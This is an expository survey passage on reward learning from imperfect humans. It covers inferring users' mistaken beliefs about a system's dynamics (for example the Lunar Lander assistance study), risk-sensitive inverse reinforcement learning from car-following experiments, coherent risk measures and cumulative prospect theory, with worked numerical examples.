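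In another simulation, the user made a more realistic mistake. She had to move an object to a target using keys that changed its speed, so it kept drifting after she released them. She believed that the keys moved the object directly and that it stopped on release, an extreme version of people's tendency to underestimate inertia. As a result, she circled the target or drifted out of bounds. From 49 training tasks, the learner correctly inferred that she believed the object had no inertia.

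### Doing what the user expected

A machine that knows a user's internal dynamics can help her without knowing her goal. In belief-aware teleoperation, it works out which next state she expected from her command and then takes the action that really leads there. Reddy and colleagues call their version *internal-to-real dynamics transfer*. If the user gives command h in state s, the machine executes the action a that minimises

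D_KL( T(s′ | s, h) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a) ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions p and q is Σ p ln(p/q). It is zero if p and q are identical and grows as q gives lower probability to outcomes that are likely under p.

Suppose the corridor robot's left key moves it left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, and the right key does the reverse. The user presses the left key and is 95% sure that the robot will go right. The divergence between her expectation and the real effect of the right key is 0.02, compared with 1.99 for the left key. The machine therefore acts as if she had pressed the right key.

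This corrects her mistakes about the machine but not her mistakes in planning. It would help a tempted walker reach the donut shop just as it would help her reach the cafe. The correction also depends on the learner being right about her beliefs. If the learner wrongly concluded that she thought the keys were swapped, the machine would reverse every correct command.

### Rewards from misguided demonstrations

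The other use for internal dynamics is to infer the reward function. Reddy and colleagues tested this on the simulated user with the consistent key confusion. They compared three learners by optimising a policy for each inferred reward function and measuring how much true reward the policy collected.

The first learner used maximum-causal-entropy IRL, a version of maximum-entropy IRL designed for uncertain outcomes, and assumed that the user knew what the keys did. It failed to learn her rewards. The second used the same algorithm with the internal dynamics estimated by inverse soft Q-learning, and it recovered her rewards accurately. The third estimated her rewards and internal dynamics together, and it did better than a random policy but much worse than the second.

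The third learner was a variant of SERD, short for "simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics". Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, had developed SERD mainly to get more out of a small number of demonstrations. Experts rarely enter bad states, so a learner sees little of what happens there. But if an expert avoids an obvious short cut, that in itself suggests where the short cut leads. SERD uses such hints by maximising

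Σ [ln P(a | s; R, T) + ln T_real(s′ | s, a)].

The user's rewards R and believed dynamics T affect only the first term, and the real dynamics T_real affect only the second. If T and T_real can differ, the machine's observed movements provide no evidence about what the user believes. The learner then faces the same ambiguity as in the corridor. According to Reddy and colleagues, the original SERD experiments avoided this problem by requiring T and T_real to be equal, a restriction that their variant removed.

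The result reflects the value of known goals more than any defect in SERD. Inverse soft Q-learning had first learned the user's beliefs from tasks with known rewards, while SERD had to infer beliefs and rewards together. Reddy and colleagues relate SERD's poor result to a theorem that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's rationality from their rewards. They also found that their own method, inverse soft Q-learning, usually struggled to learn the right dynamics when the rewards were unknown.

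All of these users were simulated and chose actions by the rule the learner assumed. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm works when its model of the user is right, but not that real people's errors come from false beliefs about dynamics.

### Twelve people land a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues tested the method on people with Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags without crashing or flying out of bounds. The player controls a main engine and two side thrusters. Each of the nine possible landing sites defined a task with a known reward.

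Seven numbers set the game's physics, including engine power and game speed. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random combinations and used the learner to estimate which one best explained how people played. Game speed mattered far more than the other six, so they then searched over game speed alone. The players' actions would have been closer to optimal if the game had been slower. This fits the impression that players underestimated gravity, since they often crashed into the ground.

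Twelve people, with an average age of 24, took part. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without. The order varied so that practice would not favour either condition. Some people played the assisted rounds first, so the assistant used a model based on the unassisted play of earlier participants. The researchers later fitted a model to each person's unassisted rounds and checked that it matched the one the assistant had used.

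With assistance, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Reddy and colleagues plot each player's rates but report only test statistics for the average effects: F(1, 11) = 109.58 for successes and 126.33 for crashes, both with p < 0.0001. With 12 players compared across two conditions, these values mean that the average improvement was about three times the standard deviation of the individual improvements. The benefit was therefore very consistent across players, but these statistics do not show how many crashes the assistance prevented.

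The lander's average speed fell by 30%. Players went from 18 actions a minute to 84, or from one every 3.3 seconds to one every 0.7 seconds, which helped them to keep the craft stable. They also rated their experience on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
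| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for "my actions were carried out". Players felt that the unassisted game already carried out their commands fairly well but did not do what they meant. The assistant closed much of that gap, though players' answers about crashing suggest that crashes were still common.

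The score for understanding the physics was higher with the assistant, but the assistant may have confirmed players' false beliefs instead of correcting them, because it made the lander behave more as they expected. If so, players would be no better prepared to fly without it.

### Were the players wrong about the physics?

Nobody can observe a player's true internal dynamics, so the learner's estimate can't be checked directly. Reddy and colleagues were confident that the estimate was accurate because the assistance based on it worked. But people might play as if the game were slower for reasons other than a wrong belief about its speed, and the assistance might still help them.

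The learner can mistake a slow reaction for a wrong belief about physics. Suppose the lander is falling at 10 metres per second and needs 10 metres to stop. A player who knows this but reacts 0.3 seconds late starts to brake at a height of about 7 metres and crashes. Braking at that height would have worked if the lander had been falling at 8.4 metres per second. The learner's model of the player doesn't include reaction time, so the learner can only attribute her late braking to a belief in different physics.

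Such delays in sensory feedback were central to one of the method's precursors. Golub and colleagues (2013) inferred internal dynamics from people's control of brain–machine interfaces, which translate neural signals into the movements of a device. Their approach required a restricted mathematical form for the dynamics and rewards. Reddy and colleagues removed that restriction but also left out the delay.

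The researchers also raise the possibility that people know the real dynamics but cannot plan with them quickly enough. A player might understand how thrust, tilt and gravity interact, yet rely on a simpler picture while the lander is falling. A player could also misjudge the lander's current speed or angle despite understanding exactly how the thrusters affect it.

The other measurements don't distinguish between these explanations. A slower lander would give players more time to react whatever they believed about gravity, which could explain the better landings and faster switching. The match between individual and pooled models suggests that the players had something in common, but that could as easily be a normal human reaction time as a shared misconception.

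In a further experiment, researchers could pause the game and ask players where the lander will be a second later. Players with false beliefs would get this wrong even with plenty of time to think. Researchers could also add a condition that slows the lander by 30% without using a model of the player's beliefs. If players improved just as much, little of the improvement would be due to the belief model.

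The cause of a person's errors may not matter much for an assistant that only has to prevent crashes. It matters more for inferring rewards, because different causes predict different behaviour in new tasks. For example, slow reactions do little harm in a turn-based game, but a false belief about gravity would persist. A learner that mistook slow reactions for a false belief would keep correcting for an error the person no longer made, and could misread good moves as evidence of a different goal. The study did not test this with people, since it used the human data for assistance and inferred rewards only from simulated users.

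### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

Inverse soft Q-learning needs tasks with known goals, which are easier to arrange in games than to find elsewhere, though teaching is one setting that has them. Rafferty and colleagues inferred students' misconceptions from their moves in educational games and used the results to give personalised hints. Their method chose from a fixed list of possible misconceptions, while inverse soft Q-learning can estimate continuous quantities.

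Researchers cannot ask animals to pursue a stated goal. To study how animals forage, *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) presents a method that infers an animal's rewards and its assumptions about the world together. An animal that returns to an empty feeder too early may value food highly, or it may think that food reappears sooner than it does. Standard IRL treats the dynamics as known, so it allows only the first explanation. Inverse optimal control, a related method, treats the rewards as known and allows only the second.

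Inverse rational control also accounts for the animal not seeing everything. It assumes the animal keeps a running estimate of hidden facts, such as whether a feeder is full, and acts optimally on that estimate. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) extends this to continuous movement. Its method trains agents to act optimally under many assumptions, then finds the assumptions that best explain the observed behaviour. It recovered the correct assumptions for a simulated agent, but tests on real behavioural data were left for future work.

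Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, applied joint inference to people's ratings of a robot. A person may give a robot's route a low rating because she dislikes the route or because she wrongly thinks the robot cannot manage it, so their Bayesian method estimates her reward function and her beliefs about the robot together. They report that the method recovered people's true preferences in a user study where the robot's appearance created false impressions of it, while earlier approaches could misinterpret those preferences completely. But when two combinations of belief and reward explain the data equally well, as in the corridor example, only the prior determines which one any such method favors.

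### Changing beliefs while the goal stays the same

The Lunar Lander study inferred beliefs that nobody could check. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, instead changed people's beliefs and observed the effect on their feedback. Their 211 participants, mostly students, helped an elf plan routes past holes in the ground to reach a cookie. A random half read that the ground was stable and the edges safe. The others read that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The elf never moved, so participants could not learn from the result.

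Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a path along the edge. They then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging a route to correct it, and placing obstacles to make the elf replan. Shaheen and colleagues measured whether this feedback was closer to the best routes for stable ground or for slippery ground.

The experiment used two backgrounds, grass and ice. People who had read the reassuring text rated the danger lower than the others did, by 1.3 standard deviations on grass and 0.9 on ice. On both backgrounds, their feedback moved about one standard deviation towards the routes that would be best on stable ground, and the researchers found no evidence that the effect depended on the type of feedback. A learner that ignored people's beliefs could therefore mistake a fear of slipping for a preference for long routes.

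Changed beliefs account for only part of this shift. The researchers estimate that changes in the danger ratings explain 0.59 standard deviations of it on grass and 0.33 on ice, or a little over half and about a third of the total. Some participants may have taken the text as a hint about which routes to choose. These estimates are less certain than the overall effect, because participants were randomly assigned a text but not a level of perceived danger. Cautious people might both see more danger and prefer safer routes, although the researchers adjusted for earlier answers and behaviour. They did not run a reward-learning algorithm on the feedback, so the size of the resulting error in the inferred rewards is unknown.

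Similar problems arise when people misjudge what a machine can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) proposes a model in which people's preferences between an agent's behaviours depend partly on what they think the agent can do. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) develops a more general theory of how a learner could use a model of such beliefs to interpret human feedback.

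### Correcting the user's picture of the machine

Designers can also try to correct a user's false belief instead of adapting the machine to it. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) considers a user who steers a robot arm towards a tissue with a joystick. The arm has correctly inferred her goal, but the most efficient path could also lead to a nearby cup, so she cannot tell whether it has inferred the right goal and keeps intervening. With the proposed method, the arm takes a path that clearly leads to the tissue, so she can see what it has inferred and adjust her commands.

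*Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026) conveys the robot's intention through touch, by changing how the robot responds to the user's input. In user studies with three scenarios and two control interfaces, this improved task performance and agreement between user and robot.

Both methods address beliefs about what the robot intends, not how it moves. But the same approach could help IRL, because a user who understands the machine comes closer to the standard assumption that people know what their actions do. While she is still learning, however, her beliefs change from one action to the next, which would violate inverse soft Q-learning's assumption that they stay fixed.

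## Risk aversion behind the wheel: the car-following study

Even a driver who understands her own car perfectly can't know what the car in front will do. If she leaves a large gap, she may dislike being close to other cars, or she may give extra weight to the small chance that the car in front will brake. The noisily rational model allows only the first explanation, because it assumes that people are *risk-neutral*, meaning that they judge an uncertain action by its average result.

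Majumdar, Singh and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (2017). Their learner infers how a driver weighs risk as well as what she wants to avoid. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues extended the method to longer plans in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017) and tested it in a realistic driving simulator. Both studies use costs, which are negative rewards, so the driver wants them to be as low as possible.

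### Two explanations for a large gap

Suppose a driver who follows closely receives a penalty of 1 with probability 0.9 and a penalty of 20 with probability 0.1, when the car ahead brakes and she hits it. Her average penalty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9. If she stays back, the penalty is always 4 because she falls behind, so a risk-neutral driver would follow closely.

But this driver judges each option by the average penalty in its worst 20% of cases. For close following, half of those cases are collisions, so the average is 10.5. Staying back has a penalty of 4 in every case, so she stays back.

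A risk-neutral learner that knows the probabilities and the other costs can adjust only the cost of a collision, c. Staying back is better on average only if 0.9 + 0.1c is more than 4, so c must be above 31. The learner might settle on 32, although the true cost is 20.

The inflated cost predicts her behaviour well until the situation changes. Suppose the probability of a collision doubles to 0.2 and staying back now costs 15. All of her worst 20% of cases are now collisions, so she treats close following as costing 20 and still stays back. The learner calculates an average cost of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 32 = 7.2 for close following and predicts that she will follow closely.

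The learner can also overestimate her caution. Suppose she must choose between colliding, which costs 20, and swerving off the road, which costs 25. Both outcomes are certain, so her attitude to risk doesn't matter and she accepts the collision, but the learner predicts that she will swerve. No single collision cost c fits all three choices, because the first requires c to be above 31, the second above 71 and the third below 25.

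### Coherent risk measures

A risk measure turns an uncertain cost into one number. The plain average is the risk-neutral case. The driver's rule, the average over the worst 20% of cases, is called *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) at level 0.2. For a cost Z that varies continuously, the general definition is

CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≥ v],

where v is the threshold that the cost exceeds with probability α. At α = 1, this is the ordinary average. As α approaches 0, it approaches the worst possible cost.

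CVaR belongs to a family called *coherent risk measures*, which Artzner and colleagues defined in 1999 by four axioms. A risk measure ρ is coherent if, for all uncertain costs Z and Z′:

- **Monotonicity:** if Z is never higher than Z′, whatever happens, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′).
- **Translation invariance:** ρ(Z + a) = ρ(Z) + a for any fixed amount a. A toll of 2 adds exactly 2 to the risk of taking a road.
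- **Positive homogeneity:** ρ(bZ) = bρ(Z) for any b ≥ 0. Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- **Subadditivity:** ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two costs together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks, so it makes sense to diversify.

Some common risk measures fail this test, including value-at-risk, which is the threshold v itself. At level 0.1, the value-at-risk of close following is only 1, because in 90% of cases the cost is no higher than 1. For two such stretches of road with independent dangers, the separate risks add up to 2. But the chance of at least one collision is 19%, which is above the 10% level, so the value-at-risk of the whole trip is 21, violating subadditivity.

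Economists have traditionally modelled risk aversion with *expected utility*, a theory in which people assign each outcome a utility, not necessarily proportional to its size, and average the utilities. Singh and colleagues object that, as Rabin showed in 2000, a utility function that makes people even slightly cautious about moderate costs also makes them unrealistically cautious about large ones. They also object to how the theory treats people who do not know the probabilities.

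### The Ellsberg paradox and the risk envelope

In the Ellsberg paradox, people choose between two urns of 100 balls each. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when a red ball pays $10, and they still prefer it when a black ball pays $10 instead. Their choice when red pays suggests that they think the second urn has fewer than 50 red balls, but their choice when black pays suggests that they think it has more. No utility function can explain both choices, because the inconsistency is in the probabilities.

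Economists call a situation *risky* if people know the probabilities and *ambiguous* if they don't. The choices make sense for someone who dislikes ambiguity. If she thinks the second urn could contain anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls and assumes the worst case for each bet, she values a bet on either colour at 0.4 × $10 = $4, compared with $5 for the first urn.

Coherent risk measures treat caution about known risks in the same way. According to a representation theorem by Artzner and colleagues, a risk measure is coherent if and only if it can be written as

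ρ(Z) = max E_q[Z],

where the maximum is over the probability distributions q in some fixed set, which is closed and convex. A risk-averse person therefore acts as if she calculated the average cost under each distribution in the set and believed the worst one. Singh and colleagues call this set the *risk envelope*. If it contains only the true distribution, she is risk-neutral. If it contains every possible distribution, she considers only the worst outcome.

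For the driver in the example, CVaR at level 0.2 allows the probability of each outcome to rise to at most five times (1/0.2) its true value. Her envelope therefore contains every collision probability from 0 to 0.5. The worst of these for close following is 0.5, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 20 = 10.5, the same result as before.

The same envelope fits a driver who does not know the probability of a collision and prepares for anything up to 0.5. The two drivers behave identically until the true probability doubles to 0.2. The risk-averse driver's limit then rises to 1, so she stays back even if doing so has a cost of 15. If the ambiguity-averse driver doesn't notice the change, her limit remains 0.5, and she follows closely because 10.5 is less than 15. Predicting behaviour under new probabilities therefore requires information about how the envelope would change, as well as its present shape.

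### Learning the envelope from single decisions

The learner starts with every possible probability distribution and uses each observed decision to rule some out. Suppose a driver chooses a gap u between 0 and 10 behind the car ahead. Her penalty is u² if the car ahead keeps going, because she falls behind, and (10 − u)² if it brakes. If it brakes with probability q, the average penalty is lowest at u = 10q.

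The learner observes her choose a gap of 3. It first finds a distribution under which no small change to this gap would reduce the average cost, taking the one with the highest average cost if several qualify. Here the braking probability is q = 0.3, which gives the gap an average cost of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 49 = 21. The learner then rules out every distribution that gives the gap an average cost above 21. Since the average cost is 9 + 40q, this excludes all braking probabilities above 0.3. If her envelope had included any of them, she would have kept a larger gap.

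Each step is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which computers solve quickly. The learner repeats the step for each decision and keeps only the distributions that it has not ruled out.

This gives an outer limit on the envelope. A driver with an envelope from 0.2 to 0.3 would also choose a gap of 3, but the learner would keep everything from 0 to 0.3. A gap of 5 has a cost of 25 whether or not the leader brakes, so every envelope that includes 0.5 leads to that choice, and the learner cannot rule out any distribution.

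Singh and colleagues proved that the method's predictions of the driver's actions converge to the correct ones as the number of optimal decisions it learns from grows, within the range of situations those decisions cover. The result requires strictly convex costs and some technical conditions, and it doesn't guarantee that the method finds the correct envelope. In a simulation with three possible outcomes, predictions became accurate after about 10 decisions, and the estimated envelope was close to the true one after about 20.

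The method needs a further step if the costs are also unknown, because probabilities and costs affect the driver's choice only through their products. A collision probability of 0.5 and a cost of 20 have the same effect as a probability of 0.1 and a cost of 100. Singh and colleagues treat each product as a single unknown, which keeps the problem linear, and then try to separate the two factors. They can do this only approximately, but in a simulation with 200 decisions, the estimated cost weights clustered near the true ones.

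The learner also cannot restore a distribution after ruling it out. Majumdar and colleagues warn that it would keep treating a driver as risk-averse even if she became risk-neutral halfway through.

### Learning from sequences of decisions

Real drivers prepare for what the leader might do and then react to what it does. Majumdar and colleagues used this division to separate a driver's costs from her attitude to risk. Once the leader has chosen a manoeuvre, the driver faces no uncertainty until the next one, so her attitude to risk does not affect her reaction. The learner can use standard IRL to infer her costs from her reactions, then infer her risk envelope from her preparations. The Lunar Lander study similarly used known goals to settle one unknown before estimating the other.

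Singh and colleagues wanted to model drivers who look two manoeuvres ahead. This requires the learner to account for what the driver would have done after each manoeuvre the leader could have made but didn't, which makes the linear method impractical. They instead used maximum likelihood, searching for the envelope and cost weights that make the observed driving most probable.

To do this, they described the envelope by an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each of the leader's manoeuvres. For any sequence of steering and pedal movements u, the learner works backwards from the end of the plan to calculate its risk τ(u). At each stage, it applies the risk measure to the immediate cost plus a "soft" minimum of the risk that remains. The probability of the sequence is

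P(u) ∝ exp(−βτ(u)).

This is the noisily rational model with risk in place of average cost, so it allows for some inconsistency in the driving. To keep the computation manageable, the model limits the driver to 15 typical sequences for the first stage and 5 for the second. However, this version has neither the proof of convergence nor the guarantee that the estimated envelope contains the true one.

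### Ten drivers and an erratic leader

In the first test by Majumdar and colleagues, ten people used a joystick to follow a car that changed speed or direction at random every two seconds. A timer showed when the next change was due. The most cautious participant dropped back before each change, then closed the gap, while others stayed close throughout. The risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten, by as much as 30%. For a ninth participant, its error was about twice that of the risk-neutral model. The inferred envelope for that person covered almost every possible distribution, perhaps because one minute of training data was not enough.

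Singh and colleagues ran the second test, again with ten people, in a commercial driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds, the lead car did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. Participants had to follow it as closely as they could without colliding. They knew the four possible manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After a minute of practice, each drove for about a minute to provide training data and another minute to test the predictions.

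In both models, drivers cared about the same things, such as the distance to the leader, differences in speed and sudden changes in acceleration. The risk-neutral model averaged costs using the leader's true probabilities. The following table shows, in per cent, how much smaller the risk-sensitive model's errors were for distance to the leader and relative speed.

| Participant | Distance | Speed |
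|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.0 | 23.1 |
| 9 | 18.6 | 17.1 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 13.3 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 10.4 |
| 8 | 9.7 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 12.7 |
| 7 | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.6 | −0.3 |

The average improvement was about 11% on both measures. The risk-sensitive model should fit the training data better because it includes the risk-neutral model as a special case. But these errors were measured on separate test data, where extra flexibility can make predictions worse.

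Accounting for risk aversion improved the model most for Participant 2. This driver stayed about six car lengths behind the leader and acted as if the probability of braking were between 0.5 and 0.85, when the actual probability was 0.3. Participant 4 stayed about three car lengths behind, and the inferred envelope showed no clear bias. The two models performed about equally well for Participant 4, as one would expect for a risk-neutral driver.

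The risk explanation fits the results for sideways movement less well. Singh and colleagues expected little difference between the models there, since the main danger came from the leader's braking and acceleration. The absolute errors were small, at 0.19 to 0.42 metres, but the risk-sensitive model reduced the error in sideways position by 12% even for the risk-neutral Participant 4, and by 21.4% for Participant 10. Some of its advantage may therefore come from flexibility that has little to do with risk.

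### Where the risk-neutral model did better

Even for Participant 2, the risk-neutral model made clearly better predictions on four occasions. The cars were five or six car lengths apart each time, so there was little danger. The risk-sensitive model predicted that the driver would accelerate less than they did, brake about 1.5 seconds earlier, or, on the last occasion, slow down more gently. Singh and colleagues attribute these errors to slight overfitting. The learner had estimated a high and very uncertain probability of braking from only a minute of driving, and more data might have narrowed the range.

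The result was different when the cars were close. In one case, with less than four car lengths between them, the risk-sensitive model gave a probability of about 0.89 to the driver braking to widen the gap. The risk-neutral model's predictions were much less certain and favoured trajectories that would have brought the cars even closer. An autonomous car sharing the road with this driver would benefit more from accurate predictions at this range than at six car lengths.

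### How the risk-neutral model changed the inferred costs

Singh and colleagues also compared the cost weights that the two models inferred for Participants 2 and 5. The weights show how much each driver appears to care about a given feature.

| Cost | Participant 2, risk-sensitive | Participant 2, risk-neutral | Participant 5, risk-sensitive | Participant 5, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being too close | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
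| Being too far behind | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Difference in speed | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Sudden changes in acceleration | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Participant 5 resembles the driver in the worked example. The risk-neutral model could explain this participant's caution only by penalizing closeness more and distance less. Those weights imply that the driver hardly minds falling behind, whereas in the risk-sensitive model falling behind is the driver's main concern.

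For Participant 2, the weights are nearly the same under both models, yet the risk-sensitive model predicted distance 22% better. The risk-neutral learner could adjust the weights, but no adjustment explained the driving well. Its weight for being too close even fell, although this driver was unusually cautious. So a learner that ignores risk may infer distorted costs for one person and predict badly for another. The drivers' true weights are unknown, however, so the comparison shows how much the models differ, not how accurate the risk-sensitive weights are.

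### Caution or a false belief?

Participant 2 may have known roughly how often the leader braked and chosen to be careful, or may have overestimated how likely braking was. A machine designed to help the driver should respect the caution in the first case, but in the second it could tell the driver the true probability.

Bad luck in the training phase is an unlikely explanation. The leader makes about 40 manoeuvres in a minute, and about 12 of them should be braking. The chance of seeing 20 or more braking manoeuvres is below 1%. All participants also faced the same sequence of manoeuvres, so the sequence can't explain why they drove so differently. But people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, especially while concentrating on driving.

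Singh and colleagues gave the risk-neutral model the true probabilities, so their comparison does not separate these explanations. A fairer comparison would use a risk-neutral driver with one wrong estimate of the probabilities, which the learner could fit to the data. The two models would differ at large gaps. A driver with an envelope would use the high end of her range for the probability that the leader brakes when braking would be dangerous, and the low end when it would help her catch up. A driver with one wrong estimate would use the same probability in both cases. However, the model's predictions for Participant 2 were also least reliable at large gaps.

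Participant 5's envelope is harder to interpret. It assigns a very low probability to the leader braking and a wide range of probabilities to the leader accelerating. Singh and colleagues link this uncertainty to the driver's habit of braking in advance to keep a safe distance. But it is not obvious why uncertainty about acceleration would make a driver brake, since a leader that accelerates moves away from the follower. The envelope may be compensating for something else the model leaves out.

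False beliefs may have affected the joystick game too. The most cautious participant dropped back further than the risk-sensitive model predicted. Majumdar and colleagues suggest that this person may have overestimated how much the leader would slow down, because the leader rarely slowed down in training. If so, the participant misjudged the size of the danger, and an envelope of probabilities cannot represent that mistake unless the learner adds more severe manoeuvres to its list.

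### Asking questions that separate risk from cost

A learner can create informative situations instead of waiting for them to arise. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) developed a method for this in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*. Its main application is automated financial advice. The learner starts with a finite list of candidates, each combining costs with a risk measure that is a weighted average of CVaR at different levels. The learner then designs choices for the person and compares her answers with the answers each candidate predicts.

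In the driving example, one candidate might be a driver who considers the worst 20% of cases and gives a collision a cost of 20, and another a risk-neutral driver who gives it a cost of 32. Both would stay back when the collision probability is 0.1 and staying back costs 3, so asking about that case can't tell them apart. Only the first would stay back at a collision probability of 0.2 and a cost of 15 for staying back.

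The learner scores each answer by its *regret*, the extra risk of the chosen option compared with the candidate's best option. If the driver stays back in the second situation, the regret is 0 for the first candidate and 15 − 7.2 = 7.8 for the second. The learner gives each candidate a probability proportional to

exp(−k × total regret),

where k determines how quickly it learns. With k = 1 and equal starting probabilities, this one answer makes the first candidate about 2,400 times as likely as the second.

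Cheng and colleagues proved that for any two candidates, there is a question that separates them, if there are at least three cost levels and some technical conditions hold. With only two levels, everyone chooses the option with the lower probability of the higher cost, whatever their attitude to risk. Random questions eventually identify the right candidate, but in simulations the learner found it significantly faster by choosing questions for which likely candidates implied very different answers. Cheng and colleagues also extended the proof to long sequences of decisions, where the person's discount factor is also unknown.

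The method works only if the list of candidates includes the right one, or at least a close one. The proofs also assume that the person always gives the best answer according to her own preferences. Cheng and colleagues think that scoring by regret could make the method more tolerant of mistakes, but they left this for later work. They limited each question to two options, partly because people may choose badly from a longer list.

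### When past gains change the next choice

People's willingness to take a risk can depend on how well they have already done. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a choice between a guaranteed €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Someone with no winnings may take the €50, while someone who has already won €1,000 may prefer to gamble.

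Their model keeps expected utility but applies it to the total reward. The person maximises E[U(total reward)], where the reward describes the task and the utility function U describes her attitude to risk. Suppose the gamble pays €150 with probability 0.4 and U is the square root. If she has won nothing so far, the gamble has an expected utility of 4.9, below the 7.1 of the certain €50. If she has already won €1,000, the gamble has an expected utility of 32.54, above the 32.40 of the certain €50, so she gambles.

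The model in the driving study cannot reproduce this change. By translation invariance, €1,000 already won shifts the value of both options equally, so it does not affect the choice. Standard IRL assumes that behaviour depends only on the present state, so it cannot reproduce the change either unless the state includes past winnings.

Lazzati and Metelli gave 15 members of their laboratory a five-step decision problem with monetary rewards and asked what they would do after earning different amounts. Ten people's answers changed with past earnings. This is good evidence that the standard assumption fails for some people, but other theories, including prospect theory, also allow past gains to matter. The sample was also small, and participants described their choices instead of playing for the money.

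The learner in this study knew the reward function and had to infer only the utility function, but behaviour in one environment was still not enough to determine it. Lazzati and Metelli proved that two utility functions can both fit all the observed behaviour yet lead to entirely different actions when either the rewards or the transition probabilities change. The utility function becomes unique if the learner sees every optimal policy in every possible environment of a given size. No real data set could provide that much, but the proof supports observing people in varied situations. Rawat and Rust describe a related 2022 result for ordinary IRL, which shows that if transition probabilities differ enough across environments, a learner's conclusions can transfer to new environments even if it has not fully identified the reward.

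Inferring the reward and the utility function U together is harder, and Lazzati and Metelli present their method as a step towards it. In their model, U doesn't affect which policy is best when every action has only one possible result, because a higher total reward always means higher utility. A learner could therefore learn about a person's goals from tasks without chance, then use risky tasks to learn the person's attitude to risk, much as Majumdar and colleagues inferred costs from drivers' reactions once the leader had moved.

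## Distorted gains, losses and probabilities: the yellow-light and cup-stacking studies

A driver who judges every option by its worst cases is cautious about all gambles, but most people are less consistent. The same person may buy insurance to avoid a risk and a lottery ticket to take one. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, explains both purchases by how people distort amounts and probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised it into *cumulative prospect theory*, which also covers gambles with many outcomes.

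In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) used the revised theory to help robots predict what people will do. They compared it with the noisily rational model in two tasks, stopping at a yellow light and stacking cups.

### A certain 100 or a likely 130

Suppose someone can have $100 for certain or a gamble that pays $130 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. The gamble pays $104 on average, but people tend to take the certain $100. With rewards in dollars, the noisily rational model gives this choice a probability of

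P(certain) = 1 / (1 + exp(4β)).

This is never above 50%, so if 80% of people take the $100, the best fit is again β = 0.

Cumulative prospect theory replaces dollar amounts with subjective values. People judge an amount x as a gain or loss from a reference point, which is zero in this example. The value of x is

v(x) = x^η for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^η for losses.

An exponent η below 1 makes each further dollar matter less, and a loss-aversion factor λ above 1 makes losses weigh more than equal gains. The theory also replaces each probability p with

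w(p) = p^ω / (p^ω + (1 − p)^ω)^(1/ω).

If ω is below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were η = 0.88, λ = 2.25, and ω = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With ω = 0.61, a 5% chance counts as 13%, a 50% chance as 42% and an 80% chance as 61%. Certainty still counts as 100%, so the step from 80% to 100% counts as 39 percentage points instead of 20.

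| Calculation | $100 for certain | $130 with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment | 100 | 104 |
| Curved values, true probabilities | 57.5 | 58.0 |
| Curved values, weighted probabilities | 57.5 | 44.0 |

With the curve alone, the gamble is still valued slightly above the $100, so the preference reverses only when the probability weighting is added. If the person then chooses by the noisily rational rule, with β = 0.1 and these values in place of the averages, she takes the $100 in 79% of cases.

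### Ranking the outcomes

The 1979 version of the theory weighted each probability separately, which causes problems when a gamble has many outcomes. Suppose a gamble pays a whole-dollar amount from $91 to $100, each with a 10% chance. With ω = 0.61, each 10% counts as 18.6%, so the weights add up to 186%. The gamble then has a value of 103, while a guaranteed $100 has a value of only 57.5, even though the gamble can never pay more than $100. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), which uses prospect theory to model people in games with AI agents, explains that the cumulative version avoids such results by sorting the outcomes first.

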